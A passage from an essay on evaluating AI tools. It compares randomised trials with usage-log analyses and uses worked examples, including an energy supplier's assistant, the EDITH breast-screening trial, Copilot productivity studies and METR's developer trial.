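Harrison and colleagues don't think that every software update creates a new treatment. The underlying model may change quickly while functions such as adaptive practice and feedback stay much the same, and results about those functions may carry over. This is reasonable but needs checking. A company can record every change, as the stricter definition requires, and write down before the trial which changes would be large enough to analyse separately.

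### When users learn

Advisers may get better at using the assistant, or come to trust it too much. They may also handle enquiries differently after it is withdrawn. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, and measuring them takes four kinds of adviser. In spring, the figures might be as follows.

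| Adviser's history | Enquiries resolved |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 60% |
| Has it for the first time | 59% |
| Has had it since winter | 66% |
| Had it since winter and has just lost it | 57% |

The immediate effect is −1 point, because the assistant distracts a newcomer. The habituation effect, the change that comes with practice, is 66 − 59 = +7, so the total (or "global") effect is +6. The skilling effect compares the advisers who have just lost the assistant with those who never had it. It is −3 points, which suggests that the first group's own skills have faded.

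A one-day trial would have shown the assistant doing harm. Switching the assistant on and off at random for each enquiry would instead overstate its benefit, because every adviser would have formed habits with it and would do worse without it than if they had never had it. If using it on half of all enquiries changed habits as much as using it on all of them, the estimated benefit would be 66 − 57 = 9 points instead of 6.

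The supplier should therefore keep most teams in one group for the whole six months. To measure the other effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose starting some people late and withdrawing the assistant from others early, at random times. This leaves fewer people in the main comparison, so a plain trial with two fixed groups can estimate the total effect more precisely. Their mathematics also assumes that the algorithm makes a single recommendation and never changes. A chat assistant doesn't fit either assumption, but Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concepts to apply.

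The assistant's effect rose from 2 points to 6 between winter and spring, which could be because an update improved the model or because advisers learned to use it better. Leaving a few randomly chosen teams on the winter version would separate the two explanations.

### When colleagues share, and when controls find their own AI

If one adviser has the assistant and a colleague at the next desk doesn't, they will share good drafts. This improves the control group's work and shrinks the measured effect. Randomising whole teams prevents most of this but makes the estimate less precise.

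The price depends on how alike teammates are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between teams rather than within them. With teams of m people, randomising teams multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With ten advisers per team and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 1,200 advisers then provide as much information as about 630 randomised individually, and the standard error is 1.4 times as large. Randomising whole sites of 100 advisers would lose much more information. Even with a lower ICC of 0.05, the design effect would be 5.95, and the 1,200 advisers would provide as much information as about 200 randomised individually.

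Counting enquiries instead of advisers doesn't solve this problem. If each adviser handles 300 enquiries, the company has 360,000 of them, in clusters of 3,000. Even an ICC of 0.003 gives a design effect of 10, which makes them equivalent to 36,000 independent enquiries. An analyst who ignored the clustering by team would report a standard error less than a third of its true size.

Some effects also spread between teams. If all 120 teams answer calls from one queue and the assistant makes half the teams faster, the control teams also get a shorter queue and calmer customers. The supplier could give each group its own queue during the trial, or randomise sites and accept the loss of precision.

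Control participants can also find other AI tools themselves. In the Medly trial, control pupils revised with anything except Medly. Only six of the 39 teacher-led trials returned a survey on how the trial had gone, and in those six, pupils reportedly used other digital platforms, such as Tassomai and Sparx Science. Harrison and colleagues therefore interpret their result as what Medly adds to existing revision.

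That is a sensible estimand if the researchers chose it. It is a problem when the protocol specifies a comparison with no AI but controls use a chatbot on their phones. In the winter example, the trial's estimate would then fall between 2 and 5 points, depending on how many controls did so. The guidelines recommend tracking use with activity logs or screen recordings and defining in advance what counts as following the assignment, for instance using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks.

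The main analysis should still compare people by the group they were randomised to. Dropping the control advisers who used a chatbot may remove the keenest people from one group and leave them in the other, which brings confounding back. The guidelines also warn that controls who know what they are missing may become discouraged, which exaggerates the effect, or try harder to compensate, which hides it.

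### Which groups are worth paying for

Regulators require a drug company to run the core trial, but a company choosing software for its advisers usually has no such obligation, so it can design its study around the decision it has to make.

The energy supplier's first priority is to test the assistant under everyday conditions, which show what it will do if the company simply buys it. This is cheap because the company only has to switch on access for some teams and read its own records. Controlled conditions cost more because they require coaches. They are worth paying for in the established teams if a poor everyday result would leave the company unsure whether to drop the assistant or train people better. For trainees and complaints teams, they make sense only if the company would consider providing coaches permanently.

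Suppose the supplier randomly assigns 30 of the 80 established teams to controlled conditions and the other 50 to everyday conditions. All 40 remaining teams also work under everyday conditions. Half the teams in each group get the assistant. Advisers' resolution rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the design effect is 1.9.

| Effect | 95% confidence interval, points either side of the estimate |
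|---|---|
| All advisers, everyday conditions | 1.5 |
| Established teams, controlled conditions | 2.5 |
| Established teams, controlled minus everyday | 3.2 |

The first row weights established teams at two thirds, their share of the company. The trial could clearly detect an average effect of 4 points, but not a gap of 2 points between the two sets of conditions, even if it included every adviser in the company.

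### What a developer can randomise

A developer controls who gets its product and in what form, which allows several kinds of trial.

| What the developer randomises | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the product | The effect of access, compared with whatever people use otherwise | People without access can go to a competitor, and the developer may never see their outcomes |
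| One feature | The effect of the feature on existing users | Gives no information about the product as a whole |
| The model version | The effect of the new version compared with the old | Gives no comparison with doing without |
| The order of a staged release | The effect of access while some people are still waiting | Ends when the last group gets the product |
| A small group held back after release | The longer-term effect of access | Costs revenue, and people in the group may find another way in |

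Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the solutions their interviewees suggested. These rollouts add very little cost when the developer already plans to release the product in stages. The developer only has to randomise the order in which customers get access, instead of starting with the most eager ones.

A developer can also randomise conditions, for example by giving a random subset of new customers a training session and a named contact, and sending the rest the standard welcome email. Randomising access as well reproduces both of FACTIVE's randomisations.

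To answer most questions about real benefit, the developer also needs a partner, such as an employer, school or hospital, that records outcomes for everyone, including people without access to the AI system.

### What an outside evaluator can randomise

An evaluator with no control over the product can recruit its own participants, pay them to work with or without the system, set them fixed tasks and mark the results. These conditions resemble a core trial more than ordinary use. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people in two equal groups and one measurement each, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation. Such a trial would probably miss an effect the size of Medly's.

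When anyone can already buy the system, an evaluator can't withhold it but can make some people more likely to use it. For example, the evaluator might offer a free subscription to a random half of a panel and then follow the whole panel.

Suppose 40% of the people without an offer use the system anyway, compared with 70% of those with one, and the average outcome is 1.5 points higher in the group with offers. The panel then contains three kinds of people. Forty per cent would use the system either way and 30% would not use it either way, so the offer makes no difference to them. The remaining 30% use it only because of the offer. They must account for the whole 1.5 points, so the average effect on them is

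1.5 ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = 5 points.

This calculation depends on several assumptions.

- Chance alone decides who gets an offer.
- The offer changes the outcome only by changing whether people use the system.
- Nobody avoids the system because of the offer.
- One person's offer does not affect another person's outcome.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail. If the offer comes with a training video that raises everyone's outcome by 0.5 points, only 1 of the 1.5 points comes from use, and the true effect is 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 points. The offer should therefore include nothing useful except access. Dividing people into users and non-users causes a similar problem, because the offer may lead existing users to use the system more.

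Even if all the assumptions hold, the 5 points apply only to people whom the offer would persuade to use the system. Enthusiasts who already pay may gain more, and people who refuse a free subscription may gain nothing. The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.3 multiplies the standard error by about 3.3. The trial therefore needs about 11 times as many people as one in which assignment fully determined use.

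Comparing only the people who used the system most with the controls can bias the estimated effect. In the Medly trial, the estimate grew as the evaluators restricted the treatment group to pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 and then 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues do not treat those figures as causal, because pupils who answer more questions may already be more motivated. A random offer avoids this problem because the calculation never compares users with non-users.

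### Access to data, consent and conflicts of interest

An outside evaluator who works with a developer can run a much larger trial under ordinary conditions, but needs the developer's full list of who was assigned to what and when, and a usage log that links to that list. People who never opened the product must stay in the analysis even though they don't appear in the log. The evaluator also needs a dated history of every change to the model, the instructions and the interface, to know which version of the product the result applies to.

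The Medly trial shows that such an arrangement can work. The evaluators randomised the pupils on their own platform, without the developer's involvement, and the allocation lists determined who could open the relevant Medly content. The outcome was the pupils' scores on a test outside the developer's product. Medly's logs contained the number of questions each pupil had answered, and the evaluators linked these numbers to the test scores through a procedure designed to protect privacy.

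It is hard to tell how common this is among the largest AI developers. Only one of the 16 people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

European rules help only a little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories that develop the most capable models to keep monitoring for systemic risks after release, and to give independent evaluators free access to their models for that purpose. This access lets evaluators test a model or give it to a panel, but it does not let them decide which of the developer's customers get a feature, or let them see what happens to those customers afterwards.

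Registering the protocol before the trial starts also protects against selective reporting, since a developer with dozens of outcomes in its records can always find one that improved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming a single main outcome in advance and reporting every departure from the plan. It also recommends a false positive rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI instead of the usual 5%. The lower rate requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow its 33 guidelines turn out better.

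Developers often pay for trials or supply free access, and they gain from good results, so they have a conflict of interest even when everyone is honest. The guidelines therefore recommend disclosing all support from AI companies, including free access, and naming who had the final decision on the design, the analysis and publication. Control over publication is the most important, because a developer that can block unfavourable results can make its product look good without changing the data.

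Consent can be harder to get right than in a drug trial. The guidelines recommend telling participants about the AI and about any recording of what they do, letting them agree to some uses of their data and not others, and offering the control group access to the AI afterwards. An adviser whose employer runs the trial may find it hard to refuse. The energy supplier could make refusing easier by keeping individual results away from line managers. Its customers are also in the trial and may not know that software is drafting the replies.

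### A trial inside a routine service

A public service can randomise the use of AI on a very large scale. EDITH, a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening, began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The universities of Warwick and Cambridge lead the trial, and about 30 screening centres are due to take part.

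The trial compares three ways of reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray). Its entry in the public register ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes them as follows.

- In the control group, two human experts read every mammogram, as they do now.
- In the first AI group, one expert reads it and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
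- In the second AI group, the AI goes first. One expert reads the mammogram if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two read it if the rating is high.

The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, although women receive a sheet saying they will be "randomly allocated to one of three groups". Everyone screened at a centre on the same day is in the same group, and each centre has an equal number of days for each group. This is cluster randomisation with very small clusters, so it should reduce precision only slightly. If a clinic day had 40 women and an ICC of 0.001, the design effect would be only 1.04.

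Each centre is also assigned an AI product at random. This makes the comparison between products fair, but weak, because it includes only about 30 centres. Near the end of the study, the researchers will also run the competing products on the same set of mammograms. This will compare the products' accuracy more precisely, but it won't show how each one affects patients.

The main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women called back for more tests in each group. The researchers regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. The trial is large because these differences are small. If current screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, then with 220,000 women in each group the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.6 per 1,000 either side of the estimated difference. With a tenth as many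 women, it would extend about 1.8 per 1,000, which is too wide to detect a gain of 1.

Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help more women. The researchers will follow the women for at least three years and count the cancers that appear between screening rounds. If the AI groups have fewer of these, the extra detections were probably useful.

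In FACTIVE's terms, EDITH runs only under everyday conditions. It includes almost everyone who attends routine screening, even women with breast implants, whose mammograms the AI may be unable to read. Two experts read those mammograms in the usual way, but the women are still counted in the group assigned to their clinic day. The result will therefore show what happens when a screening service adopts AI, including when the AI fails.

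Women learn of the trial through their screening invitation and take part unless they opt out, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Those who opt out get the standard reading, and their data stay out of the results. Because women don't know which group they are in, opt-outs are unlikely to differ much between groups. A drug trial that needed signed consent from each of 660,000 people would recruit far fewer of them, and those it did recruit would probably be healthier.

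Recruitment will last until late 2028, and the makers of the AI products may well update them before then. The register entry has no rule for updates, but the design works fairly well despite them. Because each centre runs all three kinds of day throughout, any change in the women or the equipment affects all three groups, and a software update affects only the AI days. The comparison would remain fair, though the result would be an average over software versions.

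Learning is harder to deal with. Each centre begins with a period in which two experts read the mammograms as usual but can also see the AI's result, so that they get used to it. The trial will therefore largely leave out the effect of using AI for the first time. After this period, the same experts will probably read mammograms from all three kinds of day. If working with the AI teaches them to spot cancers they used to miss, they will find more on the control days too, and the trial will understate what AI adds. If they come to rely on it and grow less careful, they will read less accurately on the control days, and the trial will overstate what AI adds. The researchers plan to track how readers behave, but measuring either effect properly would require randomly choosing some centres to go without AI altogether.

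## Why usage logs are not comparable with a randomised comparison

Suppose the energy supplier skips the trial, switches the assistant on for all 1,200 advisers and tries to work out its effect from the usage log. It could compare advisers who use the assistant with advisers who don't, or enquiries where they used it with enquiries where they didn't. Either comparison can be biased in the following ways, even if every entry in the log is accurate, and a bigger log would not remove these biases.

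| What goes wrong | Usual error in the estimated benefit | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters already differ from non-adopters | Too high if strong performers adopt first, too low if struggling ones do | Records from before adoption |
| People use the system for tasks that suit it | Too high | A record of each task's difficulty |
| Non-users and abandoned attempts leave no record | Too high if failed attempts are missing, too low if "non-users" use other AI | Outcome data that cover every person and task |
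| People who stop using the system vanish | Too high | Keeping everyone who started in the analysis |
| Follow-up has no defined start | Usually too high | One start date, with groups settled by then |
| A logged signal replaces the outcome | Either direction | Measuring the outcome itself |
| The log covers other versions | Too low if the system has since improved | A version label on every entry |

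### Who adopts the system

*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public agency. In September 2023, about 100 of them volunteered for a licence for GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. The study examined the code that 25 users and 14 non-users wrote in the year before and the year after. These are the average numbers of lines each person added per week.

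| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot users | 188 | 200 | +12 |
| Non-users | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Gap | 108 | 130 | +22 |

In the second year, Copilot users added 130 more lines a week than their colleagues, but they were already adding 108 more before they had it. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 22 lines. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of any difference between the two groups that stays constant.

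The calculation doesn't remove all the bias, because it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. Nearly half of the 22 lines come from a decline among the non-users, which Copilot can hardly have caused.

Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the users' activity after adoption. With only 25 users, they could easily have missed a modest effect, so the study is better evidence about who adopts Copilot than about its effects.

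The bias can also make an AI system look worse than it is. If the pupils who use an AI tutor are mostly failing, the tutor will look harmful, as aspirin did in Hernán and Robins's example.

### Tasks and weeks that suit the AI

Even if the supplier compared each adviser only with themselves, the enquiries they handled with the assistant might differ from those they handled without it. Suppose half of all enquiries are easy and half are hard. Advisers resolve 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with or without the assistant, but they use it for 70% of the easy enquiries and only 20% of the hard ones. The company's records will then show that advisers resolved 73% of enquiries with the assistant and 58% without it, so the assistant will appear to raise the resolution rate by 15 percentage points even though it has no effect.

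Comparing easy enquiries only with other easy ones, and hard enquiries only with other hard ones, would bring the estimate back to zero. But the company can do this only if its records show how hard each enquiry was. An adviser can hear that a customer is confused about three different bills, while the database may contain only the word "billing".

One of the stronger attempts to deal with both problems comes from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared 16,223 of the company's engineers with themselves over 43 weeks of 2025. Their outcome was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In simplified form, their model is

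ln(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + a × coding hours + b × browser hours + effect of that week's Copilot use.

The engineer term accounts for anything constant about a person, such as skill. The week term accounts for anything that affects everyone that week, such as a holiday, and the hours account for busy weeks. In the weeks of heaviest use (165 or more interactions with Copilot), the last term was 0.340. Since e^0.340 = 1.405, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in those weeks than in weeks when they did not use Copilot.

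Heilman and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Using Microsoft's AI in programs such as Word and Excel should have little effect on code, and it predicted almost no change in pull requests. An engineer's Copilot use predicted a difference of only 1–2% in teammates' output, which counts against team deadlines as the cause. The increase was largest for changes to seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

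These tests can't rule out differences between weeks that hours in the editor don't capture. Copilot makes suggestions as an engineer types, so a week of writing new code will produce more interactions than a week of debugging, even with the same hours in the editor. It will probably produce more pull requests too. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy-use weeks. Faster coding may have freed up time for reviews, but the same pattern would appear if those weeks were more productive for other reasons.

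A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers complete twice as many pull requests in an easy week as in a hard one, and 20% of the weeks without Copilot are easy. If 40% of the heavy-use weeks were easy, that alone would raise output by 17% (1.4 ÷ 1.2), and Copilot's true effect would be about 20%. Easy weeks would explain the whole 40.5% only if they made up 69% of the heavy-use weeks. So they could plausibly account for half of the estimate, but probably not all of it.

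Stray and colleagues cite randomised trials at three companies, including Microsoft, in which programmers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. These trials tested access to an earlier version, whereas the log study compares weeks of heavy use with weeks of none, so the difference between 26% and 40.5% does not measure the bias.

### Attempts and people missing from the log

Suppose advisers try the assistant on 100 enquiries. In 60 cases they send its draft and save 5 minutes each time. In the other 40 they read the draft, discard it and write their own reply, which takes 2 minutes longer than working without the assistant. If the log records only the drafts they sent, the average saving calculated from it is 5 minutes per use. The average over all attempts is (300 − 80) ÷ 100 = 2.2 minutes. Statistical adjustment can't fix this, because it can only reweight entries that exist.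 The company needs a separate record of every enquiry and how long it took.

It is also hard to tell whether people with no log entries worked without AI. Heilman and colleagues excluded engineers who had never used Copilot in the 43 weeks, because they were probably using another assistant. An analyst who counted them as working without AI would underestimate AI's effect.

Another problem is that some people try a system and give up. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from code editors made by JetBrains, comparing 400 users of the company's AI assistant with 400 non-users. The number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among users and by 75 among non-users.

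The study counted people as users only if they used the assistant in every month from April to October 2024, and as non-users only if they never used it during the two years. Anyone who tried the assistant and stopped is therefore in neither group. The researchers did interview a programmer who had given up on AI tools and described "a lot of time wasted trying to craft the right prompt".

Leaving out people who stop using a system can make it look much better than it is. Suppose 100 advisers start using the assistant. It raises the resolution rates of half of them by 6 points and lowers the rates of the other half by 4, so the average effect is +1 point. If 40 of the advisers whose rates fell stop using it, the average effect on the remaining 60 is +4.3 points. Analysts can avoid this bias by defining the group on the day people start and keeping everyone in the analysis, whatever they do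 later.

### When follow-up starts

In a trial, follow-up starts on the day of randomisation. A usage log has no such day, and analysts often sort people into groups using information recorded after follow-up has started.

Suppose the supplier wants to know whether the assistant makes advisers less likely to quit. In fact it has no effect, and 5% of staff leave each month. Half of the 1,200 advisers are keen on the assistant and use it every month for as long as they stay. The company defines regular users as people who used it in each of the past six months.

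Of the 600 keen advisers, 159 leave during that time, so the company counts them as non-regular users. None of the remaining 441, the regular users, has quit. The other group has 759 people, of whom 318 (42%) have quit. The assistant appears to prevent resignations only because nobody who resigned could qualify as a regular user.

Statisticians call this immortal time bias. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2026), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, say it arises when eligibility, treatment and follow-up do not start at the same time. They recommend rejecting outside data that have no clear starting point. The supplier could avoid the problem by choosing one date, grouping advisers by what they had done up to then, and counting resignations only from the next day.

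Sergeyuk and colleagues' study has a related weakness. They sorted programmers by their behaviour in 2024 but measured the trend in typing from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so the rise of 587 characters a month averages months before and after people adopted the assistant. They could have found the same rise if the users' typing was already growing faster before they adopted it.

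### Logged signals that stand in for outcomes

Typed characters are also an odd measure of what a coding assistant achieves, since an assistant that writes code might be expected to reduce typing. The users' deletions grew faster too, by 102 a month compared with about 8 among non-users, so it isn't clear how much of the extra typing ended up in finished programs. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that typing captures only one part of productivity. They also note that users were more active to begin with, and do not claim that the assistant caused the difference.

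Accepted suggestions are another common stand-in for productivity. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an analysis of Copilot's usage data, found that programmers accepted about 30% of the tool's suggestions, which the paper described as "representing real productivity gains". Accepting a suggestion shows only that it looked useful at the time. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study of another coding tool in which programmers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote a further 7%.

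Users' ratings may be no better. None of the 25 Copilot users at NAV IT said that their productivity had fallen, though many were committing code less often than before. The correlation between how much more productive they felt and how much their commits had changed was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Neither measure can therefore replace the other. The programmers may still have been right about their productivity, because commits are an imperfect measure too.

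In education, performance with an AI tool can be a poor guide to learning, as in Bastani and colleagues' experiment with mathematics students. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of students learning to program. Students with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students without it when they could also use it in the exam. When they could not, the difference was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. A tutoring product's log covers only the time when the AI is on, so the developer would see the better performance but not that it disappears in an exam without AI.

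A company could run a randomised trial, get an unbiased estimate of Copilot's effect on typed characters, and still not know whether its programmers were getting more done.

### Which version the log describes

The winter version of the supplier's assistant raised the resolution rate by 2 points, and the spring version raised it by 6. A log that covers both seasons mixes the two versions in whatever proportions people used them. If every entry has a version label, the analyst can separate them. But if the keenest advisers get an update first, comparing versions has the same weakness as comparing users with non-users.

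Logs can also go out of date as quickly as trials. Heilman and colleagues' data stop in December 2025 and exclude the command-line version of Copilot, which was not generally available for most of the period. Their estimate applies to the assistant built into code editors in 2025, which differs from what a company would buy today.

### An observational result inside a randomised trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used both methods to study how ChatGPT affects people's well-being. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) first used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. Most people's conversations contained little of it, and a small number of users accounted for a large share. Some users' conversations became more emotional over time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something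 in the users' lives had caused the change.

They then ran a four-week trial. They randomly assigned participants to use either text only or one of two voice modes, and to have daily conversations about personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

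Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end than at the start. No group went without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have felt differently.

In a month-long randomised trial, the participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less. This finding is still observational, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use ChatGPT more. A break-up in the second week could also increase both loneliness and use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps account for people who were already lonely, but not for a break-up during the trial.

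How long people choose to talk can affect even the comparison between voice and text. Phang and colleagues report that people with voice were less lonely than people with text "when controlling for usage duration", which means comparing people who used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time. This comparison could show a difference even if voice had no effect on loneliness, for example if voice doubled the time people spent talking.

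| | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice | Loneliness at the end, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonelier people | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Other people | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Among people who talk for 10 minutes a day, the text users are the lonelier participants, who score 3, and the voice users are the less lonely ones, who score 2. Voice therefore appears to reduce loneliness by one point. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text correctly shows no difference. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would also work in this example, but not if the difference in loneliness came from events during the month.

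To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise the amount, perhaps by capping the daily minutes of one group.

### Emulating a trial with observational data

Some of these problems come from careless analysis, and researchers can avoid them by planning an observational study as if it were a trial. In target trial emulation, they write the protocol of the trial they would like to run and then reproduce each part of it as closely as the data allow. For the supplier's assistant, the result might look like this.

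| Part of the protocol | Randomised trial | Emulation from company records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | Advisers employed on 1 January | The same |
| Groups | Access or no access | Used the assistant in the first week of January or did not |
| Assignment | By chance | By the adviser's own choice, with adjustment for team, experience and last year's results |
| Start of follow-up | Day of randomisation | 8 January for everyone |
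| Outcome | Enquiries resolved, from the contact records | The same |
| Main analysis | By assigned group | By first-week group, even if people start or stop later |

The emulation sets a clear start for follow-up, keeps people in the analysis after they stop using the assistant, and uses an outcome that the company records for everyone. But it can't reproduce random assignment, so the estimate is still biased if keen advisers tried the assistant first and the company's records don't capture keenness. The emulation also estimates the effect of using the assistant early instead of the effect of having access to it.

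RCT-DUPLICATE, a project described by Yang and colleagues, tested how well such emulations work by emulating 32 drug trials with data from three US insurance-claims databases. The researchers registered each protocol before the analysis. The correlation between the emulated and trial results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design and measurements the researchers could reproduce closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

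Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of results that the other accounts for. This was 86% for the close emulations and 28% for the others. The researchers divided the trials into close and less close emulations after the fact, which may have exaggerated the contrast. A correlation can also miss a consistent error, since it could be perfect even if every emulation overstated a drug's benefit by the same amount.

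Advertising may be a better guide to AI products, because the data come from a technology company's own logs. In an advertising experiment on Facebook, researchers randomly choose which users are eligible to see a campaign. They can then ignore the control group, compare eligible users who saw the advert with those who did not, and check whether the result matches the experiment's.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared observational and experimental estimates of the effects of 15 advertising campaigns. The two often differed, even after adjustment for extensive data on who the users were and how they behaved. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For the outcomes closest to a purchase, the median increase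 due to advertising was 5% in the experiments, but 24% according to the better of the two observational methods.

There are two likely reasons for such a large error. Facebook shows adverts to people it expects to respond, so the people who see an advert are already more likely to buy. The effect of a typical advert is also small, so even a modest remaining difference between the groups can exceed it. Both reasons could apply to an AI assistant that appears when the software predicts it will be useful and that saves people a few per cent of their time.

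### What studies of AI in programming show

None of the studies of AI coding tools discussed here provides a comparable test, because none applies both methods to the same people and the same tool. Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis comes closest by comparing the results of different kinds of study. Across 14 studies of programmers' productivity, AI raised output by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not significantly different from zero.

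Randomised and non-randomised studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.202), but this does not show that the two methods give the same answer. Only four of the 14 studies were non-randomised, and three of those were of open-source projects, while all seven laboratory studies were randomised. Comparing the two methods therefore largely means comparing laboratory exercises with open-source work.

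Random assignment did not guarantee a good study either. Maier and colleagues rated ten of the 16 productivity estimates as at higher risk of bias, and nine of those ten came from randomised studies. Common faults included departing from the planned treatment and failing to allow for what people had learned in an earlier round. The higher-risk estimates averaged 0.50 and the lower-risk ones 0.08, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

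Reviews of a wider range of work show a similar pattern. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers don't decide who gets the AI, for example because a company releases it in stages. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain than GitHub's early web-server experiment.

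These results are compatible with the idea that observational studies exaggerate benefits, because the tasks and users differ as well as the methods. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary work, so an observational study in a company can report a lower figure than a laboratory trial and still overstate the benefit in that company.

### When observational estimates match trials

The close emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE show that observational estimates can be similar to trial results. Agreement is most likely when the records contain the reasons for people's choices, and when both groups have a clear starting date and the same outcome data. Comparing two similar treatments also helps. Patients who take either of two diabetes drugs have all seen a doctor and needed treatment, whereas people who use an AI assistant may differ in many ways from people who don't. A company could probably learn more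 from its logs by comparing two assistants than by comparing an assistant with none.

Very large effects are easier to establish from usage logs. If a translation tool cuts a day's work to ten minutes at the same quality, differences between users and non-users are unlikely to explain the result, though they could explain a 5% gain in enquiries resolved. Yang and colleagues accept the argument from large effects for rare or severe diseases when a trial is impossible or unethical, provided that doctors know well how the disease develops without treatment.

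When access to an AI system depends on something unrelated to performance, comparing teams with and without it can be almost as good as a randomised trial. Suppose the supplier has enough licences for only 60 of its 120 teams and gives them to the first 60 in alphabetical order. A team's name should have nothing to do with how well it resolves enquiries, so the two halves should be comparable. The supplier should still check that both halves had similar results the year before, in case the names follow a pattern, such as complaints teams coming first.

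Without such an accident or a trial, it is hard to know whether an adjusted estimate is right. Researchers know how well RCT-DUPLICATE's emulations performed only because they had trial results to compare them with. A company that has only its usage log can emulate a trial as carefully as possible, but it can't measure how much bias is left.

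## When people will not give up the AI system for a trial

A randomised trial avoids the biases of a usage log, but only for the people and tasks that enter it. If keen users stay away because they might have to work without the AI, the results can be accurate for the participants but a poor guide to the AI's effects in ordinary use. METR, whose early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, had this problem when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools.

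### METR's trial in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it.

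Developers listed their tasks before random assignment determined whether they could use AI, so AI could not change what counted as a task, as it can in studies that count pull requests. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use AI.

The trial estimated the percentage change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

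Tasks took about 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Even in early 2025, this result was weak evidence about other settings. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumed that effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeats of the trial could plausibly have found anything from a 55% decrease in time to a 193% increase.

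### The repeat, and what programmers kept out of it

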